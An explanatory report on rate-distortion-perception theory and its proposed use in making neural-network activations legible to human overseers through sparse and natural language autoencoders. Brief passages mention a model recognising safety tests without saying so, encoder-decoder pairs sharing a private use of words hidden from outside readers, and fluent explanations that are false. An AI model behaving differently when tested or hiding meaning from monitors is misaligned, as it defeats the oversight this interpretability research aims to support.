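# What rate-distortion-perception theory implies for training human-legible representations

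## Rate, distortion, realism and legibility

Rate-distortion-perception theory is a branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression, which shrinks data by giving up on an exact copy. Claude Shannon's older theory, from the 1950s, relates the number of bits in the compressed version to how much the rebuilt copy differs from the original. *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (Blau and Michaeli, 2019) set out the newer theory, which also requires the copies to look as if they came from the real source. Engineers apply it chiefly to images and video. In 2026, researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, applied its central argument to the problem of compressing a network's internal state into something a person can read.

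### Rate and distortion

A finite string of bits can't represent an arbitrary real number exactly, so any digital recording of sound or brightness loses some information. According to *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022), lossy formats for audio, images and video routinely produce files at least ten times smaller than lossless formats do, without users noticing a drop in quality.

*Rate Distortion Theory* (Cover and Thomas, 1991) describes a pair of functions, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes n samples from a source and outputs a code, which is a whole number between 1 and $2^{nR}$, where R is the rate in bits per sample. The decoder takes the code and outputs a reconstruction, an estimate of the n samples. Distortion is the average gap between the original and the reconstruction, usually measured as the mean of the squared differences between them.

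How low can the rate go if the distortion must stay within some limit D? Shannon's answer is the rate-distortion function:

$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat{x}|x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat{X})] \le D} I(X;\hat{X})$$

Here X is the original, X̂ the reconstruction and d the measure of error. I(X; X̂) is the mutual information between X and X̂, the number of bits that the reconstruction reveals about the original. It is zero when the two are independent, and one bit when the original is a fair coin toss and the reconstruction copies it. The minimum is taken over all rules, random or not, that turn originals into reconstructions with an average error of at most D. Shannon's theorem covers sources whose samples are independent draws from one distribution. No code for such a source can use fewer than R(D) bits per sample and keep the average error within D, but codes that handle long enough runs of samples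 can get arbitrarily close to R(D).

A source produces numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the encoder has one bit for each number. The obvious scheme uses the bit to record the sign. The decoder then outputs the mean of that half of the distribution, +0.798 or −0.798, for an average squared error of 0.363. Shannon's limit for this source is $2^{-2R}$ at $R$ bits per number, which is 0.25 at one bit and falls by a factor of four with each further bit. To get from 0.363 towards 0.25, the encoder has to encode long runs of numbers together. Cover and Thomas find this surprising, since the numbers are independent.

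The sign scheme's accuracy is respectable for one bit, but its decoder outputs only two values, while the source can produce any number. Anyone who saw a dozen of its outputs could tell that they didn't come from the source.

### Why the most accurate decoder blurs

Suppose an encoder has so few bits that two different pictures get the same code. One shows a white stripe on the left of a black square, the other a white stripe on the right, and they are equally likely. What should the decoder output? Consider a single pixel that is black (0) in one picture and white (1) in the other. If the decoder outputs the brightness v, the expected squared error is

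$$\tfrac{1}{2}v^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-v)^2,$$

which is smallest at v = ½, where it equals ¼. Committing to black or to white costs ½, twice as much. So the decoder with the least error turns every disputed pixel grey, and the result is a square with two faint stripes. Neither original looks like that.

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, start from the standard fact that the best guess under squared error is always the posterior mean, which is the average of all the originals that fit the evidence, each weighted by its probability. An average of valid images need not be a valid image. In their smallest example, a source takes only the values −1, 0 and 1 and is observed through random noise. The least-squares estimate can land anywhere between −1 and 1, so nearly all of its outputs are values that the source never produces. When Blau and Michaeli used the same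 rule to remove noise from pictures of handwritten digits, the digits came out smeared.

A decoder that outputs the single most probable original avoids the averages that squared error produces, but it can leave out less probable values entirely. In the three-value example, it never outputs 0 once 1 and −1 are each more than about 1.65 times as probable as 0. In Blau and Michaeli's digit experiment, which included one blank image for every ten digits, it output more and more blanks as the noise grew. The same problem occurs without noise when compressing tosses of a biased coin. If heads comes up one time in ten, an exact record takes about 0.47 bits per toss, and a record with 5% errors takes about 0.18. A record with 10% errors takes no bits, because the decoder can output tails every time, which is a possible result for each toss but leaves the sequence without any heads.

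In each of these cases, the decoder outputs a compromise between the originals that share a code. With fewer bits, more originals share each code, so the compromise has to cover more of them. This is why codecs built only to minimise error tend to produce smooth, unnatural pictures, particularly at low bitrates, a tendency noted in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026).

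### Realism as a distance between distributions

Blau and Michaeli define realism as the closeness between the probability distribution of originals and the distribution of reconstructions that the decoder produces over many originals. They call this perceptual quality, hence "perception" in the theory's name. A divergence measures how far apart two distributions p and q are. It is zero when they coincide and positive otherwise.

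Three divergences come up often. A small example compares a one-pixel source, which is black half the time and white half the time, with a decoder that outputs black 75% of the time and white 25% of the time.

- KL divergence is the average, under p, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities: $\sum p \log_2 (p/q)$. For the lopsided pixel it is about 0.21 bits.
- Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability: $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum |p-q|$. For the lopsided pixel it is 0.25.
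- Wasserstein-2 distance treats probability as sand and finds the cheapest way to move one heap into the shape of the other, where cost is the average squared distance that the sand travels; the Wasserstein-2 distance is the square root of that cost. Here a quarter of the sand travels a distance of 1, so the cost is 0.25 and the distance is 0.5.

Total variation determines how well an ideal judge can tell real samples from reconstructions. If the judge sees one sample that is equally likely to be either, its best success rate is ½ plus half the total variation. That is 62.5% for the lopsided pixel and 50%, no better than guessing, when the distributions match.

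The blurring decoder outputs mid-grey every time. Total variation rises to 1, its maximum, because a single output is enough to tell the decoder from the source. KL divergence is infinite because the source puts probability on black and white and the decoder puts none there. But the Wasserstein-2 distance stays at 0.5, because all the probability mass moves, though only half as far. All three measures are zero only when the decoder's distribution matches the source's, but they differ widely in how they score a decoder that falls short. Blau and Michaeli left open which divergence best matches human perception.

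An output can be realistic without being accurate. A decoder that ignored the code and output a random genuine photograph would score perfectly on all three divergences but would be useless for transmitting images. The theory's central object, the rate-distortion-perception function, is therefore the lowest rate that meets both a distortion limit and a realism limit.

### From images to activations

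A language model turns its input into long vectors of numbers called activations, one at each layer for each position in the text. Activations hold a great deal of information about what the model is computing, but as raw numbers they are opaque to a human reader (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). An overseer would still like to read them, because a model may treat a safety test as a test without mentioning it in its output, and the activations are a natural place to look for what the output omits.

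Two tools for this job are built like compressors, each with a source, an encoder, a code, a decoder and an error to minimise. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from a few active features in a large learned dictionary, and people then try to work out what each feature stands for. A natural language autoencoder uses two language models instead of a dictionary. One writes a description of the activation and the other turns the description back into an activation, so "an English description takes the place of the code" (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026).

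### Readable, true and useful

"Readable" hides several different wishes, and much of the trouble in this field comes from running them together.

A representation is legible, in roughly the everyday sense, if a competent human can say what it asserts. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) uses "legibility" to mean how easy a model's written reasoning is to read and understand. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) contrasts legibility with auditability. An auditor can reconstruct an agent's actions from a complete log but may still not understand them.

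An explanation is faithful if its claims are true of the activation or model it describes. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) applies this test to each claim separately, which is sensible because a paragraph can contain both true and false claims.

A representation is useful to an overseer if the overseer judges better with it than without it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) makes this precise for explanations of activations by requiring that a monitor who reads the explanation can tell a true account of the activation from a false one that closely resembles it.

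An example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows that legibility, faithfulness and usefulness can differ. When they ran their autoencoder on a passage about Korean historical records, the description it produced said that the passage refers to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty. The passage does not mention them. This confabulation is legible, fluent and specific, but false. It is still useful to an overseer who sorts transcripts by topic, because the theme is right. For an overseer who needs to know whether the model had read a particular document, it is worse than no description. The description "this is a passage of prose" would be legible and true but would help nobody. The raw activation is as faithful as possible, but no one can read it.

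In that example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the claim against the passage, because nobody can check it directly against the activation. But a model reading about Korean records might well represent the annals internally without having seen the title. Faithfulness concerns what is in the model, and the passage is only a proxy for that.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with a wider gap between truth about the model and truth about the world. A language model examined some C code and argued that null characters embedded in a string would make a length check come out too small and cause a buffer overflow. The argument is legible and may faithfully report how the model reached its verdict, but it is wrong because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same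 null character. A jury of three other language models, given the code, the reasoning and a reference answer, relied on the argument and accepted it unanimously, while a human expert rejected it.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs, which makes faithfulness a kind of usefulness. Anyone can test whether an explanation meets this definition, but the result depends on the observer as well as the explanation. A true explanation would count as unfaithful if the observer were too weak to use it. Keeping faithfulness and usefulness separate lets us distinguish a flaw in the explanation from a limitation of the observer.

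Faithfulness and legibility sometimes improve together, but not reliably. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance*, training a model to rely on its written reasoning also made that reasoning more legible, by 1.5 points on average as scored by another language model. But in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which step in a model's reasoning text had causally influenced a later step, and they chose correctly only 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide the failures an overseer is looking for.

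### The proposed analogy

Low reconstruction error does not guarantee realism in image compression or legibility in interpretability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in their method's reconstruction objective requires the description to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. Even gibberish satisfies the objective if the decoder can rebuild the activation from it.

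In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) cite Blau and Michaeli's argument that rate and distortion leave out a quality people care about, and argue that sparse autoencoders have the same structural problem. The quality they want is for each feature to stand for one concept. A polysemantic feature, which mixes several concepts, can rebuild activations efficiently and still be very hard to interpret. They replace the realism limit with a limit on polysemanticity.

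| | Image compression | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Source | An image | An activation |
| Code | A string of bits | A few active features, or an English description |
| Reconstruction | The image that the decoder outputs | The activation that the decoder outputs |
| Third constraint | Reconstructions follow the distribution of real images | The code is legible: one concept per feature, or text that a person can understand |

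The entries in the bottom row do not correspond. In image compression, people look at the reconstructed picture rather than the bits, and realism is a condition on that picture. In interpretability, people look at the code and use the rebuilt activation only as a check. Realism is also a property of a whole distribution of outputs, whereas an overseer usually has one explanation to read and wants to know what it means.

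If a penalty on the distance between two distributions makes decoded pictures look like photographs, a penalty on the distance between a machine's descriptions and ordinary English might keep those descriptions readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already include a KL-divergence penalty in their training, along with a first phase in which both models learn from ordinary summaries. This report mainly asks whether such a penalty can secure legibility, and what evidence would settle the question. The penalty alone cannot secure faithfulness, because fluent English unrelated to the activation would satisfy it, just as a random photograph would satisfy the penalty on pictures. Requiring low reconstruction error as well forces the text to carry information about the activation, but the encoder and decoder might still share a private way of using words that an outside reader would not understand.

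## What has been proved about the cost of realism

A penalty on the distance between distributions makes decoded pictures look more natural, but it reduces accuracy or requires more bits. Information theorists have proved when this tradeoff is unavoidable and how large it can get, and they have worked it out exactly for a few simple sources.

### Accuracy against realism

The first theorems concern image restoration. An estimator receives a damaged signal Y, such as a noisy or low-resolution picture, and outputs a guess X̂ at the original X. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli ask how realistic the guesses can be if their average error must stay within a limit D:

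$$P(D) = \min\, d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}})$$

The minimum is over all estimators whose average error, as measured by Δ(X, X̂), is at most D. The divergence is d, so a low P means high realism. Blau and Michaeli prove that P(D) never rises as D increases, whatever the measure of error. They also prove that the curve is convex if the divergence is convex in its second argument, which means that the divergence of a mixture of two output distributions is no larger than the average of their two divergences, weighted in the same proportions as the mixture. KL divergence and total variation both satisfy this condition.

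In one of their examples, the original comes from a normal distribution with variance 1, the damage adds independent normal noise with variance 1, and the estimator multiplies what it receives by a constant a. The squared error is smallest at a = ½, where it equals 0.50. But the guesses then have a variance of only 0.5, so they lie too close to zero, which is the one-dimensional equivalent of blur. Raising a to about 0.71 gives the guesses exactly the same distribution as the originals, with variance 1, but increases the error to 0.586.

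Most of that improvement requires little extra error. Accepting an error of 0.51 instead of 0.50 cuts the KL divergence from 0.22 bits to 0.08, while removing the remaining 0.08 bits raises the error from 0.51 to 0.586. Convexity implies this pattern in general. The closer an estimator gets to the least possible error, the more realism it gives up for each further gain in accuracy, and the same holds in reverse as it approaches perfect realism.

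Blau and Michaeli also looked for the tradeoff in practice. They compared 16 algorithms that enlarge pictures fourfold, scoring error in six ways and realism with an automatic measure of how much a picture's statistics differ from those of natural images. On all six plots, no algorithm combined low error with high realism. That could mean only that nobody had built a better algorithm yet, so the theorem is stronger evidence of the tradeoff than the plots are.

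### Adding the bits

In restoration, the damage is given. In compression, the designer also chooses the encoder, which decides what information survives. Blau and Michaeli therefore define the rate-distortion-perception function as

$$R(D,P) = \min_{p(\hat{x}|x)} I(X;\hat{X}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat{X})] \le D, \quad d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}}) \le P$$

R(D,P) is Shannon's rate-distortion function with one more condition. If P is infinite, the condition has no effect, so R(D,∞) is Shannon's R(D). If P is zero, the reconstructions must have exactly the same distribution as the source, which is perfect realism.

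R(D,P) never rises when either limit loosens, and this needs no assumptions. It is also convex if the divergence is convex in its second argument. The proof takes one rule for turning originals into reconstructions that meets the limits D₁ and P₁, and another that meets D₂ and P₂, and uses a fair coin to choose between them. The average error is then the average of the two errors, the divergence is at most the average of the two divergences, and the mutual information is at most the average of the two rates. So the value of R midway between the two pairs of limits is at most the average of its values at those pairs. Convexity makes the function much easier to compute, and Stavrou, Serra and Kountouris (2026), in *Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, describe iterative algorithms for computing it when the source distribution is known.

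It is almost trivial that the rate can't fall when the realism limit tightens. R(D,P) is a minimum, and tightening any constraint, whether or not it concerns realism, can only remove candidates from the set over which the minimum is taken.

Blau and Michaeli prove that, under a mild condition, the rate strictly rises when the decoder must be perfectly realistic. They consider a code with zero bits. The decoder then receives no information about the original, so its output is independent of the original. Let k(z) be the average error from always outputting z. The most accurate decoder outputs only values that minimize k(z). A perfectly realistic decoder has to output every value the source can produce, in the same proportions as the source. One decoder can do both only if every value the source can produce minimizes k(z).

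For squared error on pictures, k(z) differs between pictures, because it is lower for a picture close to the average of all pictures than for an unusual one. A perfectly realistic decoder therefore needs some bits to reach the error level that the most accurate decoder reaches with none. The proof guarantees that perfect realism requires extra bits at that error level, but not at every level. At zero error, for instance, the reconstruction is an exact copy, so making it realistic takes no extra bits.

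Coin tosses give one case where the condition fails and one where it holds. With a fair coin, "always heads" and "always tails" are each wrong half the time, so the two values tie. If error means the share of wrong tosses, perfect realism costs nothing at any rate. With the coin that comes up heads one time in ten, the values don't tie, and Blau and Michaeli derive the whole function, using total variation as the divergence. Their formula gives these figures for perfect realism:

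- At 5% errors, the rate rises from 0.18 bits per toss to 0.22. Without the realism condition, the best decoder would output heads only 5.6% of the time.
- At 10% errors, the rate rises from zero to 0.09 bits, because outputting tails every time is no longer allowed.
- At zero bits, the error rises from 10% to 18%, which is how often two independent tosses of this coin disagree.

### Why a better error measure doesn't help

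One possible explanation for the blur is that squared error is a crude measure of how different two pictures look. A popular alternative compares the pictures' deep features, which are the activations they produce at an intermediate layer of a trained neural network. Would the most accurate decoder under such a measure automatically be realistic?

For one particular source, minimizing some distortion measures can also give perfect realism. If the source in the earlier three-value example produces only −1 and 1, equally often, then the decoder that outputs the most probable original is perfectly realistic. But this is a coincidence of that source, because if 0 has a 1% chance, the decoder still never outputs it and so is no longer perfectly realistic.

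Blau and Michaeli prove that every measure with a single best decoder is fragile in this way, as long as the damage leaves more than one possible original. The best guess for a given Y depends on which originals could have produced it and how probable each one is, not on how often that Y occurs. Suppose some damaged signals become more common and others rarer, while everything else stays the same. The distributions of originals and guesses both shift, and they stay equal under every such change only if, for each Y, the guesses are distributed exactly as the possible originals are. A decoder that guesses this way can have the least error only if all its guesses for a given Y tie for the least error, in which case there is no single best decoder.

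Decoders can tie for the lowest error on deep features, because the early layers of a network discard information and two different pictures can have identical features. Blau and Michaeli prove that when decoders tie, at least one of them is unrealistic. Minimising the error might still produce a realistic decoder, but the objective does not favour it over the others. Their comparison of 16 algorithms used six error measures, one of them based on deep features, and no algorithm combined low error with high realism on that measure either. The conflict was somewhat milder for measures that capture what a picture shows, as it was in their later compression experiment on handwritten digits.

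A designer who wants realism therefore has to add a separate term for it to the training objective. This requirement justifies the distance penalty in theory, at least for pictures.

### At most twice the squared error

In the earlier example, two striped pictures share a code. Where the pictures differ, choosing black or white for a pixel doubles its expected squared error compared with grey. So a decoder that outputs one of the two pictures with equal probability has twice the error of the blurring decoder, but it always outputs a genuine picture, and it outputs each one as often as the source does.

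Blau and Michaeli show that the same method, called posterior sampling, works for any source under squared error. The decoder draws one plausible original given the code instead of averaging all of them. Let Z be the code, m the probability-weighted average of all originals that share it, and X̃ the decoder's draw.

1. For each code, X̃ has the same distribution as the original X. This remains true after averaging over all codes, so the reconstructions follow the source's distribution exactly and every divergence is zero.
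2. The difference X − X̃ equals (X − m) − (X̃ − m). Squaring it and taking the average gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|X-\tilde{X}\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|X-m\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\tilde{X}-m\|^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}\langle X-m,\ \tilde{X}-m\rangle$$

3. Given the code, X and X̃ are independent draws with the same mean m, so the last term is zero. They also have the same spread around m, so the first two terms are equal. The total is 2E‖X − m‖².
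4. The decoder that outputs m has the least squared error possible for this code, and that error is E‖X − m‖². Posterior sampling has exactly twice as much.
5. The encoder hasn't changed, so neither has the number of bits.

The rate-distortion-perception function satisfies R(D,0) ≤ R(D/2,∞), which means that perfect realism at squared error D never takes more bits than ordinary compression at squared error D/2. The derivation also applies to restoration, with the damaged signal in place of the code. In Blau and Michaeli's comparison of image-enlarging algorithms, the most realistic ones had a root-mean-square error nearly √2 times that of the most accurate ones, so their squared error was nearly double.

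The bound says nothing about whether a cleverer decoder could get away with less. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Rate-Distortion-Perception Representations for Lossy Compression*, answer this for any fixed code. The least error compatible with perfect realism is

$$\mathbb{E}\|X-m\|^2 + W_2^2(p_m, p_X)$$

The second term is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the distributions of the blurred reconstructions and the source. It is the extra mean squared error that realism requires, and it equals the smallest mean squared distance over all ways of moving the blurred distribution onto the real one. One way is to match each blurred output with the originals behind it, which gives a mean squared distance of E‖X − m‖². The smallest distance can't exceed that, which gives the factor of two again.

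Sometimes perfect realism cannot be achieved without doubling the error. The one-bit scheme that records only the sign of a normally distributed number has an error of 0.363, with outputs of +0.798 and −0.798. To turn these two values into a bell curve with the least added error, we spread the positive one over the positive half and the negative one over the negative half. This adds another 0.363, for a total of 0.727.

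Yan, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *On Perceptual Lossy Compression*, prove that requiring entire sequences of reconstructions to be realistic always exactly doubles the distortion if the encoder and decoder share no random bits. *Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression* (2026) also gives an exact doubling for decoders without shared randomness. The rate-distortion-perception function constrains only the distribution of a single reconstruction, and this weaker requirement can increase distortion by much less.

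### The Gaussian case

The clearest example is a source of normally distributed numbers with standard deviation σ, under squared error and squared Wasserstein-2 distance. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best reconstruction is also normally distributed, jointly with the original. This leaves only two quantities to choose, the reconstruction's standard deviation s and its covariance θ with the original. The error is then σ² + s² − 2θ, the Wasserstein-2 distance is the gap between σ and s, and the mutual information is

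$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{\sigma^2 s^2}{\sigma^2 s^2 - \theta^2}$$

When the realism limit binds, the best choice is to let the reconstruction be as narrow as the limit allows, so s = σ − √P. Solving the error equation for θ and substituting it gives the full formula:

$$R(D,P) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \dfrac{\sigma^2 s^2}{\sigma^2 s^2 - \left(\frac{\sigma^2+s^2-D}{2}\right)^2} & \text{if } \sqrt{P} \le \sigma - \sqrt{|\sigma^2 - D|} \\[2ex] \max\left\{\dfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \dfrac{\sigma^2}{D},\ 0\right\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

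The second line is Shannon's function, which applies when the limit is loose enough for ordinary compression to meet it anyway.

The formula is easier to interpret when solved for the error, as Chen and Khisti write it. With ρ short for √(1 − 2^(−2R)), the least error at R bits per number is

$$D(R,P) = \sigma^2 2^{-2R} + \left[\left(\sigma(1-\rho) - \sqrt{P}\right)_+\right]^2$$

where the plus sign means that a negative value counts as zero. The first term is Shannon's limit and the second is the price of realism. The most accurate reconstruction has a standard deviation of only σρ, so it is too narrow by σ(1 − ρ). The limit tolerates a shortfall of √P. The decoder has to make up the rest by stretching its output, and the price is the square of the amount it makes up.

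With σ = 1 and one bit per number, ρ is 0.866, and the standard deviation of the most accurate reconstruction is too small by 0.134. Multiplying every output by about 1.155 corrects this and raises the error from 0.25 to 0.25 + 0.134², or about 0.268. Posterior sampling from the same reconstruction would raise it to 0.50. Stretching adds much less error because these reconstructions already have the right bell shape and need only more width, whereas posterior sampling adds fresh noise unrelated to the original. Closing half of the 0.134 gap adds a quarter as much error as closing all of it.

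| Bits per number | Least error | Least error with perfect realism | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.871 | 1.280 | 1.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.586 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.268 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.0635 | 1.02 |

The half-bit row has the same figures as the restoration example because a signal mixed with an equal amount of noise carries exactly half a bit about the original. The ratio in the last column is 2/(1 + ρ), which falls from 2 towards 1 as bits are added. With no bits, the decoder can only draw a number at random, which doubles the error. Perfect realism adds almost no error once there are two bits.

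The number of extra bits that perfect realism requires follows the same pattern. Holding the error at 0.25 takes 1.047 bits with perfect realism, compared with 1 bit without it. Holding the error at 1 takes 0.21 bits instead of none.

The relative penalty for realism is therefore largest when bits are scarce. If the theory applies to descriptions of activations at all, it probably applies in this regime, because a paragraph of English has to stand in for thousands of numbers.

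The normal distribution is the worst case. In *A Self-Coupling Gaussian Extremal Inequality for Information-Constrained Optimal Transport*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that no source with the same mean and variance has a higher minimum error at the same rate and realism limit. Under perfect realism, the original and the reconstruction have the same variance, so the squared error is 2σ²(1 − c), where c is the correlation between them. Zou and colleagues show that R bits always suffice for a correlation of at least ρ, and that every source of single numbers that isn't normal does strictly better at any positive rate. At half a bit with perfect realism, a source that outputs +1 or −1 with equal probability has an error of about 0.44, compared with 0.586 for the normal source. The theorem limits the error itself, so it doesn't imply that realism raises the error by a smaller percentage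 for other sources.

Realism also changes what the code should contain. When a signal has several independent normal components, ordinary compression gives its bits to the ones that vary most and ignores the weakest, which in pictures are often fine detail. Chen and Khisti point out that under an active realism limit, even the weakest component gets some bits. A decoder that must be realistic can't leave a component blank, and filling it with random values produces twice the squared error of leaving it out, so even a little information about it helps. The amounts can be tiny. If two components with variances of 1 and 0.04 share one bit, perfect realism moves only about 0.013 bits to the weaker one.

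### What the theorems take for granted

All of these results assume that the designer knows the source's distribution. Posterior sampling needs the exact probability of every original that could have produced a code. Nobody can write those probabilities down for photographs, so engineers train networks to approximate them from examples. The factor of two holds for an exact sampler but is not guaranteed for a network that has learned the wrong probabilities.

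The theorems also concern the best possible codes. Blau and Michaeli originally proved only that no code can use fewer bits than R(D,P), not that any code could achieve it. Later coding theorems, which Chen and Khisti review, established that codes for long runs of samples can. For a single sample, Zhang and colleagues proved that, with shared random bits, the best code needs at most R + log₂(R + 1) + 5 bits on average, where R is the value of the function. The overhead is at most about 18 bits for a picture at 10,000 bits, which is negligible, but for a single number at one bit the bound is seven bits, which is too loose to be useful.

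Even with a known source and perfect codes, we still wouldn't know whether a divergence measures what people perceive. *A Synonymous Variational Perspective on the Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2026) points out that researchers adopt divergences as a widely accepted modelling assumption and don't derive them from first principles. Blau and Michaeli's theorems hold for nearly any divergence, so they give no basis for choosing one.

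The choice of divergence matters whenever realism is imperfect. Suppose a source outputs black (0) or white (1), and a decoder outputs 0.01 for black and 0.99 for white. No viewer would notice the difference, but the total variation is 1, the same as for a decoder that always outputs mid-grey. The Wasserstein-2 distance is 0.01 for the first decoder and 0.5 for the grey one, which is closer to what a person would report. *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (Hamdi and Gündüz, 2026) surveys newer definitions of realism, including some based on critics that judge reconstructions in batches.

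At perfect realism, the choice of divergence makes no difference. Even an ideal judge of single reconstructions can then only guess, and a human judge is much weaker. The extra rate or distortion that perfect realism requires is therefore an upper limit on the amount needed to convince people, and only experiments with people can establish how much lower that amount is.

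## How the cost depends on the way realism is defined

For a normally distributed source with variance 1 and a code of one bit per number, perfect realism raises the squared error from 0.25 to 0.268 under one definition of realism and to 0.50 under another. Under both definitions, an ideal judge can't tell the outputs from the source, but the definitions differ in how much of the output the judge sees at once. The higher figure applies only when the encoder and decoder share no random bits.

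### Symbols, sequences and codes

The encoder takes a run of n samples and sends a code J, from which the decoder produces n reconstructions. Information theorists call each sample a symbol, although one symbol can be a whole picture. Chen and Khisti describe three ways to limit the divergence φ between originals and reconstructions. The symbol-level constraint compares the two distributions one position at a time:

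$$\frac{\phi(p_X, p_{\hat{X}_1}) + \cdots + \phi(p_X, p_{\hat{X}_n})}{n} \le P$$

Symbol-level realism requires each reconstructed symbol, viewed alone, to look like a sample from the source. It doesn't constrain how the symbols fit together. Hamdi and Gündüz give the example of a decoder for fair coin tosses that outputs either 010101… or 101010…, with equal probability. Every position is heads half the time, so this decoder is perfectly realistic at the symbol level, even though neither sequence looks like a series of coin tosses.

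The sequence-level constraint compares whole runs:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\phi(p_{X^n},\, p_{\hat{X}^n}) \le P$$

Now the judge sees all n reconstructions together and can look for any pattern among them. The alternating coin sequences fail because a fair coin almost never produces them.

The conditional constraint takes the originals that share a code and compares them with what the decoder produces from that code:

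$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_J\big[\phi(p_{X^n|J},\, p_{\hat{X}^n|J})\big] \le P$$

Suppose half of all pictures show cats and half show dogs, and the code records only which animal is shown. A decoder that outputs a random dog picture for the cat code and a random cat picture for the dog code reproduces the source's distribution exactly. It therefore satisfies the symbol-level and sequence-level constraints, under which only the distortion limit can rule it out, but it violates the conditional constraint.

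Salehkalaibar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff Based on the Conditional-Distribution Perception Measure*, analysed this constraint because engineers had already found that it gave better-looking pictures. They explain the improvement this way: in a codec built for low error, each code stands for one blurred picture, and judging realism code by code makes the decoder add fine detail that suits that picture without moving far from it. Penalties on text involve the same choice between judging a whole population and judging input by input.

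In video, where each frame is a symbol, the definition of realism affects what viewers see. Chen and Khisti report that judging the current and all earlier frames as one sequence keeps them consistent with each other, but lets errors in one frame carry over into later ones. Judging each frame separately gives the decoder more freedom to correct earlier errors.

### Random bits that both sides know

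A short code can't specify all the detail in a realistic output, so the decoder may have to generate some of it at random. If only the decoder has the random bits, the encoder can't adapt the code to them. Common randomness removes this limitation by giving both the encoder and the decoder the same random bits in advance.

*On the Rate-Distortion-Perception Function* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a random point on a circle of radius 1. The encoder can send one bit, and the reconstructions must cover the circle evenly, as the originals do.

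- With private randomness, the bit records which half of the circle contains the point, and the decoder picks a random point in that half. The expected squared error is 2 − 8/π², or about 1.19, and no scheme without shared randomness can do better.
- With common randomness, both sides first rotate the dividing line by the same random angle. The encoder reports which half contains the point, and the decoder outputs the midpoint of that half's arc. The random rotation makes the midpoints cover the circle evenly, and the error is only 2 − 4/π, or about 0.73.

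Without a realism constraint, the decoder would output a point inside the circle, with an error of about 0.59. Requiring perfect realism doubles that error if the randomness is private, but raises it by only 22% if the randomness is shared.

### What the coding theorems establish

The circle example encodes one point at a time. Over long runs, the value of shared randomness depends on the realism constraint.

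In *A coding theorem for the rate-distortion-perception function* (2021), Theis and Wagner proved that codes can get down to the rate R(D,P) under the symbol-level constraint if the encoder and decoder share unlimited random bits. They asked whether weaker conditions would be enough, and Chen and colleagues proved that the two sides don't need to share any random bits. If the realism limit is above zero, the encoder and decoder can both be deterministic. For perfect realism, private random bits are enough.

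A deterministic decoder with one bit per point can cover a circle almost evenly because each reconstruction can depend on the bits for the whole run. A run of 100 points has 100 bits, so the reconstruction of any single point can take a great many values. The run as a whole still has at most 2¹⁰⁰ possible reconstructions, but a symbol-level judge sees only one position at a time.

If the source has an entropy of H bits per symbol, an exact record of a run of n symbols takes about nH bits. A deterministic code with a lower rate R can produce at most 2^(nR) different runs, which is too few to reproduce the source's distribution, and a judge that compares whole sequences would detect the missing variety. Random bits have to supply that variety, so it now matters whether the encoder and decoder both know them.

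Chen and colleagues show that with unlimited common randomness, perfect realism for whole sequences takes no more bits than perfect realism for single symbols. *Successive Refinement Under Strong-Sense Perfect Perception* (2026) extends the analysis to codes sent in stages, where later bits improve an earlier reconstruction. Sending the code in stages still takes no extra bits for coin tosses, whether fair or biased.

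Without common randomness, and with squared error and squared Wasserstein-2 distance, Chen and Khisti give the least error under the sequence-level constraint as

$$D(R) + \left[\left(\sqrt{D(R)} - \sqrt{P}\right)_+\right]^2$$

where D(R) is the least error with no realism limit. At P = 0, the total is exactly 2D(R). This is how the normal source at one bit gets its error of 0.50, compared with 0.268 under the symbol-level constraint. The decoder that reaches 0.268 only stretches the most accurate reconstructions, which gives each number the right bell curve but leaves the run on a list of at most 2ⁿ possibilities. To make whole runs realistic with private randomness, the decoder has to add fresh noise, as posterior sampling does.

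Hamdi and Gündüz set out how many shared bits would avoid this, at perfect sequence-level realism. Let V stand for everything the decoder works from apart from its private randomness, and let C be the number of shared random bits per symbol. The requirements are

$$R \ge I(X;V), \qquad R + C \ge I(\hat{X};V)$$

The code alone has to carry all the information about the original. The code and the shared bits together have to account for everything in the output that isn't private noise, so if C is zero, the code has to account for all of that by itself.

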